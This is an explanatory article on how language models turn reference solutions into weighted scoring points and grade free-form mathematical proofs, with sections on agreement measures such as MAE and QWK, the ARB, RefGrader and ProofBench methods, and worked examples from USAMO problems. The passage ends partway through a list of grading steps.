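# Grading Step-by-Step Solutions with Scoring Points That Language Models Extract from Reference Solutions

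## Marking schemes, partial credit and how agreement between markers is measured

A marking scheme lists the steps and results that earn marks in a written solution, and how many marks each is worth. Exam boards and mathematics competitions prepare one for each problem. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a scheme from a worked solution and mark other solutions against it. This interests teachers because exam scripts take so long to mark. It also interests AI developers, who need to score very large numbers of solutions written by models, both in benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and in training.

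The *reference solution* is a worked solution that the marker takes as correct. The *candidate solution* is the one being marked, written by a student or a model. A *scoring point* is one step or result that earns a stated number of marks. The *marking scheme*, which many papers call a rubric, comes from the reference solution. It consists of all the scoring points for one problem, their marks, any deductions, and any *caps*, which are rules that limit the total mark when a named flaw is present. *Partial credit* means marks for correct progress in a solution that is incomplete or wrong at the end. The *grader model* is the language model that assigns marks. The *expert mark* is the mark a qualified human gives, and it is the standard of comparison.

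### Why the final answer is not enough

Most tests of mathematical ability in language models compare a solution's final answer with a stored one. A short program can do this, but a proof has no final answer to compare. For example, Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every large enough odd n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. The question already states the conclusion, so only the argument can earn marks. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, give this as one reason why proof marking still relies on expensive experts.

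When a problem does have a final answer, a solution can reach it through faulty reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants check the reasoning in model solutions that reached the correct numerical answer to contest problems. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models, had similar final-answer accuracy. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, and only 59.5% of o3's answers had a correct proof.

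Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that took a shortcut by guessing, searching numerically, or recalling an answer and checking that it fits. A panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged eleven models' solutions to hard science and mathematics problems. Among the solutions that a final-answer check would have credited, the panel flagged between 8.2% (for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (for GPT-4.1). Measured against PhD experts' labels, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. That seems fair for the high rates, but false alarms could account for much of a rate as low as 8%.

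In their main example, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to give it. A model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers near 200,162, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication does prove the answer. Whether the solution earns full marks depends on whether the examiner wanted the primes or the derivation, so examiners need to specify this in the marking scheme.

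The opposite case, in which the steps are good but the answer is wrong, is common. *PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on olympiad-level physics problems, both by the final answer and by the average mark for individual steps. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro served as the graders. All 18 models scored higher on steps. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, got 28.1% of the answers right and earned 49.6% of the step marks. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the graders divided each response into its own steps and easy opening steps raise the average. Even so, students often set up a problem correctly and then slip in the algebra, and a teacher can't learn from a zero what went wrong.

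Stored answers also contain mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. All six had flaws, and in many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference was wrong. Scoring points do not fix this, because a scheme derived from a faulty reference solution spreads the error across several marks.

### How examiners divide a solution into marks

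Exam boards publish their marking schemes, so it is easy to see how they divide the marks. In Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics Higher* (2026), question 1 gives three marks for rewriting 2x² + 20x + 3 in the form p(x + q)² + r. Students get one mark for taking out the common factor 2, one for completing the square as 2(x + 5)², and one for reaching 2(x + 5)² − 47. The scheme also gives three marks for a second method, which expands the target form and compares coefficients.

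In one sample response, the candidate takes the factor out wrongly, writes 2(x² + 20x) + 3, and loses the first mark. The candidate then completes the square correctly for that expression and earns both remaining marks, even though the final answer, 2(x + 10)² − 197, is wrong. This is *follow-through credit*, which is given for later steps that are right given an earlier mistake. A candidate who writes the correct answer with no working also gets two marks out of three.

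AQA, an English exam board, labels its marks by type. In AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), a method mark rewards a correct method that could lead to the answer, an accuracy mark rewards the correct result of such a method, and an independent mark rewards a fact or reason regardless of method. A student can earn a dependent mark only after earning an earlier mark. The scheme specifies where follow-through applies. In one example, a student gets a first matrix wrong and loses that mark, but then multiplies the wrong matrix correctly and earns both the method mark and the follow-through accuracy mark.

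The two boards differ on correct final answers given without working. AQA gives them full marks unless the scheme says otherwise or the question asks for working or a proof. Qualifications Scotland gives them no marks unless the scheme says otherwise. A grader model's instructions need to state which rule applies, because the model doesn't get the training in which human markers learn it.

No marking scheme anticipates every *alternative solution*, meaning a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference solution. OCR's *Clarification to mark schemes for GCSE Mathematics* (2025) tells markers to give, as far as possible, equivalent marks for equivalent work. Instructions for grader models use the same rule. The prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a small model to prove theorems, tells the grader to match each step of an unfamiliar proof to the scoring point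 with the same logical role. This matching takes judgement, as does deciding how much credit to give partly correct work. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) ran its graders under both a strict and a liberal reading of the same scheme because it considers both legitimate interpretations of partial credit.

The alternative to point-by-point marking is a single overall judgement. Bramley (2008), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, uses three categories from British examining. An *objective* item has one acceptable answer. A *points-based* item has a list of creditworthy points, usually one per mark, which the marker must find in the response. A *levels-based* item has descriptions of several standards of work, each with a band of marks, and the marker picks the band that fits best. Essay questions are usually levels-based.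 Asking a grader model to read a whole proof and give it a mark from 0 to 7 is close to levels-based marking, while giving the model a list of scoring points makes the marking points-based.

Bramley compared more than 114,000 pairs of marks given by examiners and their team leaders on 38 exam papers. Agreement was lower on items worth more marks. Among items worth the same number of marks, exact agreement was about 3 percentage points lower for points-based items than for objective ones. It was lower still when the scheme accepted more valid points than there were marks to give. Markers may therefore also disagree more on proofs, where several routes can deserve credit.

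A single problem can also be marked in either style. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors write two schemes for the same projectile question. The first rated six skills from 0 to 3 across the whole response, so the marker had to weigh evidence from all three parts of the question at once. The second was a checklist that tied points to particular steps and results in each part. They found that marking was more consistent with the checklist, though each scheme was used on a different set of ten scripts.

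Writing a good checklist for each problem takes an expert's time, which language models may save. First, a model reads the reference solution, picks out the steps that matter and writes a marking scheme. Then a grader model, which may be the same one, marks each candidate solution against the scheme. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) uses such a procedure for olympiad proofs, with seven marks to distribute over the main steps. The grader can also mark the same solution several times and combine the marks, which is called *ensembling*. Because the two stages are separate, a teacher can read and correct the scheme before any candidate solution is marked.

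### The measures of agreement

To test a grader model, researchers collect solutions that already have expert marks, have the model mark them too, and compare. Write $y_i$ for the expert mark on solution $i$, $\hat y_i$ for the grader's mark, and $n$ for the number of solutions. Three measures concern the size of the gaps:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat y_i-y_i| \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2} \qquad \text{Bias}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)$$

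The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap in marks. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the gaps before averaging, so one miss of four marks weighs as much as sixteen misses of one. Bias keeps the sign: a positive value means that the grader marks too generously. *Within-one agreement* is the share of solutions on which the two marks differ by at most one:

$$\text{Within-one}=\frac1n\,\#\{\,i:\ |\hat y_i-y_i|\le 1\,\}$$

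The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of marks lie on a rising straight line. Restate each mark as its distance from that marker's average, in units of that marker's standard deviation (the typical distance of the marks from their average). The correlation is the average product of the two restated marks. With $m$ and $\hat m$ for the two averages and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$ for the two standard deviations,

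$$r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_i-m}{\sigma_y}\right)\left(\frac{\hat y_i-\hat m}{\sigma_{\hat y}}\right)$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. It equals 1 whenever the two sets of marks fall on a rising straight line, so a grader that gave every solution two marks more than the human marker did would still score 1. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) therefore classes correlations as measures of association, not of agreement, and prefers the measure described next.

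Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce. Let $O_{ij}$ be the share of solutions to which the expert gave mark $i$ and the grader mark $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the share to expect if each marker handed out the same marks as before but to solutions at random, which is the expert's share of $i$ times the grader's share of $j$. Weight every pair of marks by the square of the gap between them, and add up:

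$$D_{\text{observed}}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij},\qquad D_{\text{chance}}=\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij},\qquad \text{QWK}=1-\frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

A value of 1 means identical marks, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. Papers usually divide the squared gaps by a constant that depends on the length of the scale, but it cancels. The top of the fraction is the mean squared gap, and underneath is the mean squared gap between two independent draws, which equals the two variances plus the squared bias. So the formula reduces to

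$$\text{QWK}=1-\frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma_y^2+\sigma_{\hat y}^2+\text{Bias}^2}$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}^2$ are the variances of the expert and grader marks. This form makes it plain that QWK depends on how widely the marks spread as well as on how large the errors are.

For example, if an expert gives five solutions to a seven-mark problem 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and the grader gives them 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, the gaps are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The gaps sum to 3, so MAE is 0.6, and because the grader never marks below the expert, the bias is +0.6. The squared gaps sum to 5, so RMSE is exactly 1.0. Four of the five marks, or 80%, are within one mark of the expert's. The Pearson correlation is about 0.99. The variances of the two sets of marks are 6.56 and 3.44, and the squared bias is 0.36, so QWK is 1 − 1/10.36, or about 0.90.

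The correlation of 0.99 overstates this grader's accuracy. The grader marked the three better solutions correctly, but it gave two marks to a solution worth nothing and three to a solution worth two. These errors barely lower the correlation because they don't change the order of the solutions. The pattern is realistic. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of model judges on university-level proofs, describes judges that rarely give a zero to a solution containing any coherent mathematics, even when that mathematics is irrelevant to the problem.

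A bias near zero can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofGrader, a grader built on o3. It marked 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. These errors nearly cancel on average, but 23% of the solutions received a mark that was wrong by more than a point.

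The *intraclass correlation* is the usual measure of agreement among more than two markers. It is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the solutions, and the rest comes from the markers. Tang and colleagues used it to compare four instructors with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The measure has several versions, some of which ignore a constant difference in severity between markers, so two papers can report different values for the same marks.

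### When most solutions get the same mark

On hard problems, many solutions earn 0, some earn 7 and few fall in between. This skew can distort each of the agreement measures, as two invented cases with ten solutions each show. In the first, the expert gives nine 0s and one 7, and the grader gives every solution 0. In the second, the expert and the grader each give nine 7s and one 6, but they give the 6 to different solutions.

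| Measure | Five-solution example above | Grader that always gives 0 | The 6 on different solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Bias | +0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |
| RMSE | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Within-one agreement | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | undefined | −0.11 |
| QWK | 0.90 | 0 | −0.11 |

The lazy grader reaches 90% within-one agreement without reading anything, but its low QWK reveals the problem. In the last column, QWK is misleadingly low. It falls below chance level even though no mark is off by more than one, because the marks hardly vary and chance alone would produce almost no disagreement.

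Real data show the same pattern. Mahdavi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark model-written solutions to problems from the 2025 USAMO and International Mathematical Olympiad, in one pass and without a reference solution. Because so many solutions had an expert mark of zero, the researchers kept only about one in seven of those. The Pearson correlation was 0.665, but QWK was only 0.359. Within-one agreement was 32%, whereas always giving the most common mark would have reached 56%. The MAE was 2.32 marks, whereas giving every solution the average expert mark would have reduced it to 1.87. As in the five-solution example, the grader marked weak solutions too generously and was much more accurate on solutions worth 5 or more. Mahdavi and colleagues note that it would have performed well if it had only had to judge solutions correct or incorrect.

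Researchers have tried several ways to address these problems. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports within-one agreement alongside QWK because both its human and its model marks cluster around their averages. *Exposía* (2026) reports several measures and, for heavily skewed criteria, emphasizes weighted agreement without the correction for chance. That measure avoids the problem in the table's last column but is open to the one in the column before it. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) ranks exact agreement below QWK because unevenly distributed marks distort it. With any of these measures, it helps to also report the score of a grader that always gives the same mark, and to show the errors separately for weak, middling and strong solutions.

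### Human markers as the yardstick

Suppose a grader model agrees exactly with an expert on 70% of seven-mark solutions. Whether that is good depends on how often a second expert would agree with the first. Bramley found that the rate of exact agreement on a longer item was close to the rate at which markers would agree on every one of a set of independent one-mark items worth the same total. If two experts agree on 95% of single marks, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on all seven marks about 70% of the time, which is as often as the model agrees with the expert.

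A fixed QWK threshold cannot replace this comparison. Automated scoring has often used a QWK of 0.70 as the standard. Ospanov and colleagues adopt it as a cautious minimum but warn that it is not a universal rule; their own two annotators reached 0.76. The reduced formula shows that QWK depends on the spread of the marks as well as the RMSE. At an RMSE of 1.0, the five-solution example has a QWK of 0.90, but QWK is only 0.5 if there is no bias and the marks are bunched so that each variance is 1. Human agreement on the same solutions, or on a fair sample of the same pool, also changes with the spread of the marks.

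An automatic grader can agree with a human marker more often than two human markers agree with each other. The judges of Dekoninck and colleagues gave the same correct-or-incorrect verdict on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them marked. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then $(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904$, and $p$ is about 5%. A flawless grader would then agree with a single judge on about 95% of proofs. Assuming independence probably understates the judges' error rate, though. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements to errors that one judge had overlooked, and a subtle error that both judges overlooked would count as agreement. For high-stakes marks, it is therefore safer to use a mark agreed by several markers as the expert mark.

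Another way to compare a model with human markers is to substitute it for one of them and see whether the group's agreement falls. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) did this with student answers about judging online sources. With the best model for each task, agreement did not fall on 91 of 103 criteria. The study still recommends checking a model against human marks for each task and criterion, because the best set-up varied. Average agreement can also hide differences between scripts. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with the instructors least on middling scripts, where the mark depends most on partial credit.

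## How a model turns a reference solution into weighted scoring points

The method goes back to *ARB* (2023), a benchmark of graduate-level problems by Sawada, Paleka and colleagues. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write marking schemes for the mathematics and physics problems that ask for a formula or a proof. Each prompt began with an example problem, its reference solution and a marking scheme that the researchers had written by hand. It then gave the new problem and its reference solution, and told GPT-4 to break the problem into parts whose marks add up to 10. A second prompt asked GPT-4 to mark one of its own solutions using the finished scheme.

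Sawada and colleagues rated the schemes on two scales from 1 to 5. For coverage, meaning how well a scheme captures the key steps, GPT-4's schemes averaged 4.42 on physics formulas, 4.26 on mathematical formulas and 3.94 on proofs. For the spread of marks over the steps, the averages were 4.16, 4.00 and 4.06. They concluded that GPT-4 found the crucial steps but struggled to weight them by importance. The ratings only weakly support the claim about weighting, since the spread of marks scored about a quarter of a point below coverage on formulas and slightly above it on proofs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model of the same year, was clearly worse and tended to concentrate the marks on one or two steps.

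These results are dated, because the GPT-4 of March 2023 was a weak solver by current standards. Human markers gave its proofs an average of 2.65 out of 10. It rarely made much progress with an approach outside the scheme, so *ARB* gives little evidence about alternative solutions. One of *ARB*'s examples is still instructive because it contains two mistakes in wording that a stronger model could also make.

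The problem asks for the largest triangle that fits inside an ellipse with semi-axes a and b. The reference solution writes each corner as (a cos t, b sin t) and uses a determinant to show that the triangle's area is ab times the area of a matching triangle in a circle of radius 1. The largest triangle in a circle is equilateral, which gives a maximum of 3√3ab/4. GPT-4 turned this into five scoring points of two marks each:

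- writing the corners in terms of t
- expressing the area with the determinant formula
- connecting the problem to the unit circle
- identifying that the largest triangle is equilateral
- reaching the final answer

The candidate solution, also by GPT-4, used the shoelace formula for the area, which expands to the same expression as the determinant. The grader gave it no credit for this point because the scheme specified the determinant formula. The solution did have an error in this step, a² instead of ab, but the grader did not withhold credit for that reason.

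The grader then gave two marks for identifying the equilateral triangle, although the candidate had claimed that the largest triangles in the ellipse itself are equilateral, which is false unless the ellipse is a circle. In the reference solution, the equilateral triangle is the one in the circle, but the scoring point refers only to "the inscribed triangle". That scoring point was too lenient because it left out a condition, and another was too strict because it required a particular formula. The choice of steps was reasonable in both cases.

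### Preparing several reference solutions

Mahdavi and colleagues start from a collection of reference solutions instead of one. Their RefGrader procedure has five steps, each a separate call to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. The first four steps build the scoring scheme, and the fifth marks the candidate solution.

The model first sorts reference solutions from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where contestants discuss olympiad problems. It discards posts that contain only comments. For each remaining post, it lists the main steps, which are the two to five ideas that are key to solving the problem. It then clusters posts that have the same main steps in the same order, even if their notation or style differs. Finally, it picks one post to represent each cluster, preferring the shortest that is still coherent, then the most direct, then the best typeset.

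That list doesn't include correctness. The clustering prompt keeps any genuine attempt, even one that may be wrong, but the later grading prompt treats the reference as guaranteed correct. Mahdavi and colleagues define their references as correct solutions, so the procedure assumes they have already been screened. Anyone who runs these prompts on raw forum posts needs to add a correctness check.

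In the second step, the model lists the main steps of the candidate solution and looks for the reference solution that follows the most similar path. It mainly compares how many opening steps the two have in common. If references tie, the model counts how many steps each one shares with the candidate in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

Suppose the candidate's steps are A, C, D, and the two references go A, B, C, D and A, C, E. The first reference contains all three of the candidate's steps, but only A matches before the sequences differ at B. The second matches on A and C, so the rule selects it. That reference has no counterpart to D, so the scheme has no point for D, and the grader must work out what the step is worth. The rule favours references that begin like the candidate's solution, which is sensible if the opening idea determines the approach but less so if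 the opening is routine.

In the third step, the model again names the two to five main ideas in the chosen reference solution and lists the sub-steps needed to carry out each one. It also explains what obstacle each idea removes, why a solver might miss the idea, and which general technique it uses. The next prompt includes this commentary to help the model decide how many marks to give each idea.

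The fourth step divides the seven marks among the main ideas, in whole numbers. A candidate earns all of an idea's marks by completing all its sub-steps. For incomplete work, the scheme deducts in half marks, roughly in proportion to the sub-steps missing. If an idea is worth two marks and has four sub-steps, a candidate who completes two of them gets one mark, and a candidate who completes three gets one and a half. Missing a harder sub-step may lose the candidate more marks. The scheme must also describe what solutions worth 5, 6 and 7 look like and define what earns no marks. The grading prompt requires a whole-number total but doesn't specify how to round half marks.

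The clustering, analysis and scheme depend only on the problem, so they can be prepared before any candidate solution arrives. Only the matching and marking need to run for each candidate. With four clusters and 100 candidates, preparation takes nine calls: one to cluster the references, and two per cluster to analyse its representative and write its scheme. Matching and marking take another 200, for a total of 209 calls, compared with 500 if all five steps ran for every candidate.

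The saving makes marking less consistent. With four clusters, the model writes four schemes for the same problem, each from a different reference solution. Two candidates who are each halfway to a proof may get different marks because their routes have different schemes. RefGrader never prompts the model to compare the schemes, so a careful user would do this before marking begins. With only one reference solution, as is usual for a school exam, the clustering and matching steps are unnecessary and this inconsistency doesn't arise.

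### Marks for hard ideas, or for results

Mahdavi and colleagues also tried two refinements of the scheme. In the first, the model gives every main idea and sub-step an *approachability* score from 1 to 5, taking the viewpoint of an experienced olympiad contestant. The score measures how easy it is to see that the step is needed in this particular problem. A famous inequality can still get a low score if nothing in the problem hints at it. The paper's main text describes the marks as proportional to these scores, but the prompt makes the relation inverse, so a low score brings more marks:

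| Approachability score | What it means | Suggested marks out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few strong contestants would think of it | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | It takes real creativity or a clever twist | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | A good contestant might find it after some exploration | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | Many contestants would find it by working systematically | 1 |
| 5 | It is a standard or obvious move | 1 |

The model then adjusts the marks until they total seven, and may merge minor steps into one point.

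The second refinement awards marks for *milestones*, which are intermediate results that any solution must establish, whatever its method. The model is prompted to describe what the candidate must prove, but not how. The prompt gives "Set up a quadratic equation in lambda = b/d" as an example of a scoring point to avoid and "Derive a constraint equation relating the key ratios" as a better one. Basic transformations and standard bounds get one or two marks, central insights get two to four, and combining the results into an answer gets one or two. Fractional marks are rounded down.

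The approachability and milestone prompts both give more marks to harder steps, as does the plain baseline prompt. Approachability adds an explicit score for each step, with a reason. Milestones change what a scoring point describes, which matters most when the candidate uses a different method from the reference solution.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, each refinement brought the marks somewhat closer to the experts' than the plain scheme did, but combining them was less accurate than using either alone. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the two ideas conflict because approachability describes a step in one particular solution, while a milestone may be easy to reach by one route and hard by another. This is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

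### Points, worthless observations and deductions

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* uses a tighter format for ProofBench, its set of 145 competition problems with 435 model-written solutions and expert marks. Each marking scheme contains the scoring points, a list of observations that earn no points, and a list of deductions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes too, but from a single prompt. The format follows guidance by Evan Chen, who has published marking schemes for the USEMO, an American olympiad. *QED-Nano* still used this format in 2026.

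Each scoring point is worth a whole number of marks. Of the seven marks available, at least four go to the main idea and critical steps, and at most three go to routine work. Each point has a tag that shows whether its marks add to the total or are capped as part of a group. When two points reward filling the same gap, the candidate gets only the larger award. If the reference offers several routes, the scheme sets out a separate chain of points for each, and the grader counts only the best chain. Without that rule, a candidate could earn three marks for starting one route and three for starting another, and reach six out of seven without proving anything. A lemma that helps on several routes counts once.

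The list of worthless observations includes restatements of the problem, conjectures without proof and explorations that lead nowhere. Without this list, the grader has to decide how to treat everything that the scheme doesn't give marks for. *ARB* shows why the list is useful. GPT-4's main error as a grader there was giving partial credit to attempts entirely outside the scheme, which the human markers always gave zero. It gave its own proofs an average of 3.8 out of 10, while the humans gave them 2.65.

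A deduction in ProofBench is either a flat penalty of one or two marks or a cap on the total. Only the single largest deduction applies, so a good solution cannot lose all its marks to several small faults. Slips in notation or arithmetic lose no marks unless they invalidate the argument. If a candidate submits several proofs, the grader scores the best one but may cap the total, for instance at five marks, if the proofs contradict each other.

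The prompt also instructs the model to treat the official solution as correct and never report errors in it. This stops the model from rewriting the solution when it should be writing a scheme. But it also stops the model from flagging a faulty reference, which would take little extra work because the model has to read every step anyway. A separate check beforehand would fix this. Unlike the prompt in *ARB*, the final prompt also contains no worked example. The team tried both versions, and two experts slightly preferred the schemes written without one.

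### The scheme for USAMO 2025 Problem 2

Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO illustrates the format. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of the form $a_kx^k+\dots+a_1x+a_0$ that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The reference solution is a proof by contradiction. Suppose all the roots are real. Keeping only k + 1 of them preserves the conditions, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1. Dividing out one root at a time gives n polynomials of degree n − 1, each with a zero coefficient. The zero can't be the first or last coefficient, which leaves n − 2 places. By the pigeonhole principle, two of the polynomials must have their zero in the same place.

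Let $x+r_1$ and $x+r_2$ be the factors divided out to make those two polynomials, and let Q be what remains of P without either factor, with $b_m$ as its coefficient of $x^m$. If the shared zero is at $x^m$, then

$$r_1b_m+b_{m-1}=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_2b_m+b_{m-1}=0.$$

Subtracting gives $(r_1-r_2)b_m=0$. The roots are distinct, so $b_m=0$, and then $b_{m-1}=0$. Q therefore has two consecutive zero coefficients. The last step uses the lemma that a polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and distinct. This contradicts the assumption about P.

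Gemini 2.5 Pro divided the marks like this:

| Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reducing the problem to n = k + 1 and setting it up, or proving the case k = 1 completely |
| 2 | Using the pigeonhole principle to find two polynomials with a zero in the same place |
| 2 | Deducing that Q has two consecutive zero coefficients |
| 2 | Proving the lemma, with one mark for a partial proof |

The total can't exceed 6 if the candidate fails to justify the reduction, 5 if the proof of the lemma is flawed, or 3 if the solution stops after the pigeonhole step. The candidate loses one mark for minor gaps, such as not using the fact that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ. The candidate gets no marks for stating theorems without applying them, checking specific examples, assuming the reduction without justification, or noticing that none of the roots is zero.

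The division follows the argument well, and six of the seven marks go to the most important steps. The caps work less well. The cap for solutions that stop after the pigeonhole step usually has no effect, because they earn at most three marks anyway. The cap at 6 is nearly redundant too, because a candidate who doesn't justify the reduction should already have lost the first mark. The cap at 5 has an odd effect. A candidate who completes everything except the lemma already has five marks and can't gain another for a flawed attempt at it, while a weaker candidate with three marks elsewhere could gain one for the same attempt.

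The flat deduction carries a different risk, which is that a grader may penalize the same gap twice. If the candidate never used the fact that $r_1$ and $r_2$ differ, the grader may withhold a mark from the third scoring point and then subtract another. A cap is safer in this respect because it doesn't change a total that is already at or below the cap. Anyone checking a model-written scheme can find such problems by inventing a few imperfect solutions and adding up their marks.

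### Splitting the solution and linking its parts

Anyone writing a prompt to extract scoring points has to decide how finely to divide the argument. Small points make each decision easier for the grader, which fits Bramley's finding that human markers agree less on items worth more marks. But they also tend to reward routine work, which has the most steps to list. The ProofBench prompt forbids splitting routine algebra into three or more one-mark points, because such a split could give a candidate three of the seven marks without any real idea.

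RefGrader's two levels are a compromise, with marks for a few main ideas and sub-steps to guide partial credit. The result still depends on how the model happens to list the sub-steps. If an idea is worth two marks, each sub-step is worth about one mark when the model lists two and about half a mark when it lists four. A candidate who has done only the difficult half of the work may therefore get one mark if the model lists the easy half as a single sub-step, but half a mark if it splits the easy half into three. The instruction to penalise harder omissions more heavily reduces this effect, but how much depends on the model's judgement.

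Grading schemes differ on whether a later point can earn marks when an earlier one fails. The reference answers in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of model graders on human solutions, carry cumulative marks. A note of "3 points" beside a line means that a student earns three marks if every step up to that line is correct. In ProofBench, the points are meant to be logically independent, and their marks are usually added up.

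These two rules can give different totals. A candidate for the USAMO problem might do the reduction and the pigeonhole step, fail to find the consecutive zeros, and still prove the lemma correctly. Adding the points gives 1 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 5, while a cumulative scheme with the same marks would give 3. The ProofBench scheme is somewhat ambiguous here, because a grader might decide that this solution "stops" after the pigeonhole step and apply the cap.

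Neither rule suits every problem. Stopping at 3 seems harsh when a solution proves the lemma, which doesn't depend on anything before it. In a calculation where every line uses the one before, adding points gives follow-through credit, and the examiner has to decide whether to allow that. *PACE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for proving research conjectures, uses grading schemes that split a proof into supporting and central claims, each with a weight and a list of the claims it relies on. A claim can't earn full credit while one of its prerequisites is missing. *PACE* reports one total that counts only fully established claims and another that keeps partial credit.

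RefGrader's plain prompt asks the model to identify which ideas depend on others, but doesn't require the finished scheme to record those dependencies. The grader then has to reconstruct them while marking. Requiring the model to list them beside the scoring points would take one more line in the prompt.

### Deciding what a step is worth

The ellipse scheme gives every step two marks. An even split is easy to produce and defend, and an appendix to *ARB* calls this one well balanced. But under this scheme, writing the corners as (a cos t, b sin t), a standard opening move, earns the same credit as reducing the ellipse to a circle, which is the idea that solves the problem.

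Weighting by difficulty corrects this, and it suits competitions, which aim to separate contestants by insight. School exams test whether students have learned what they were taught, so in the Scottish question on completing the square, taking out the common factor earns a third of the marks even though it is easy. A teacher who borrows an olympiad prompt would get a scheme that undervalues the skills the course taught. The prompt therefore needs to explain the purpose of the exam as well as supply the solution.

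Difficulty is also hard to judge from a finished solution, in which every step follows neatly from the last. RefGrader therefore asks the model to imagine a contestant who doesn't yet have the solution. The resulting scores are still guesses, and the procedure doesn't compare them with how many contestants found each step. A teacher with past scripts could make that comparison and change the marks by hand.

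### Wording a point so that other methods can earn it

A reference solution shows one way to solve a problem, and a model that summarises it tends to write down the methods it uses. The experts who reviewed ProofBench's schemes noticed that partial credit usually followed the official solution. In their example, Problem 1 of the 2024 USEMO, the model's schemes spread the marks over the steps of that solution, but the official marking scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the candidate had proved. A candidate who proved a weaker bound by a different method would get some marks under the official scheme but possibly none under the model's. The experts suggested that the prompt should ask for such alternatives, for instance a smaller mark for a named weaker bound.

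Milestones help because they name a result, but the result has to be specific. RefGrader's milestone prompt suggests replacing "Apply AM-GM" (the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means) with "Establish a lower bound for the objective function". Even a trivial lower bound would satisfy that wording, taken literally. A better point would state the bound, as in "prove that the expression is at least 8", which would still allow any method but give the grader something definite to check.

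The same repair works on the ellipse scheme. "Use the determinant formula" could become "show that the area is ab times the area of the corresponding triangle in the unit circle". A solution could then earn the point with the determinant, the shoelace formula, or a geometric argument that stretches the circle into the ellipse. The next point would say that the triangle *in the circle* is equilateral. GPT-4's solution would earn neither point, because it made an error in the area and drew a false conclusion about the ellipse. Its total would fall from four marks to two, and it would lose marks for mathematical reasons. The milestone prompt also includes a useful test for the whole scheme, which is whether a candidate who had established every listed result would have solved the problem.

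Even a well-worded result may apply to only one solution route. Someone might solve the USAMO problem without forming Q, and their proof would then contain nothing that matches the point about Q's consecutive zeros. Separate chains of points, or separate schemes for different references, cover only the routes that somebody has already found. *PACE* therefore judges the proof as a whole as well as its parts. It penalizes an alternative proof for omitting a listed claim only if the proof's own argument needs that claim. A complete proof can thus score low on the listed claims, and in that case the score doesn't indicate the grade it deserves.

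## How a grader model applies scoring points to a free-form solution

Candidates write their solutions without seeing the marking scheme, so nothing in a script shows which line belongs to which scoring point. The grader has to make that connection. For each candidate solution, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. Read the whole solution and work out what route it takes.
2. For each scoring point, find the passage that bears on it, if there is one.
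3. Check that the passage is correct and justified.
4. Give a verdict on the point, which may be yes, no or a share of its marks.
5. Decide which deductions and caps apply.
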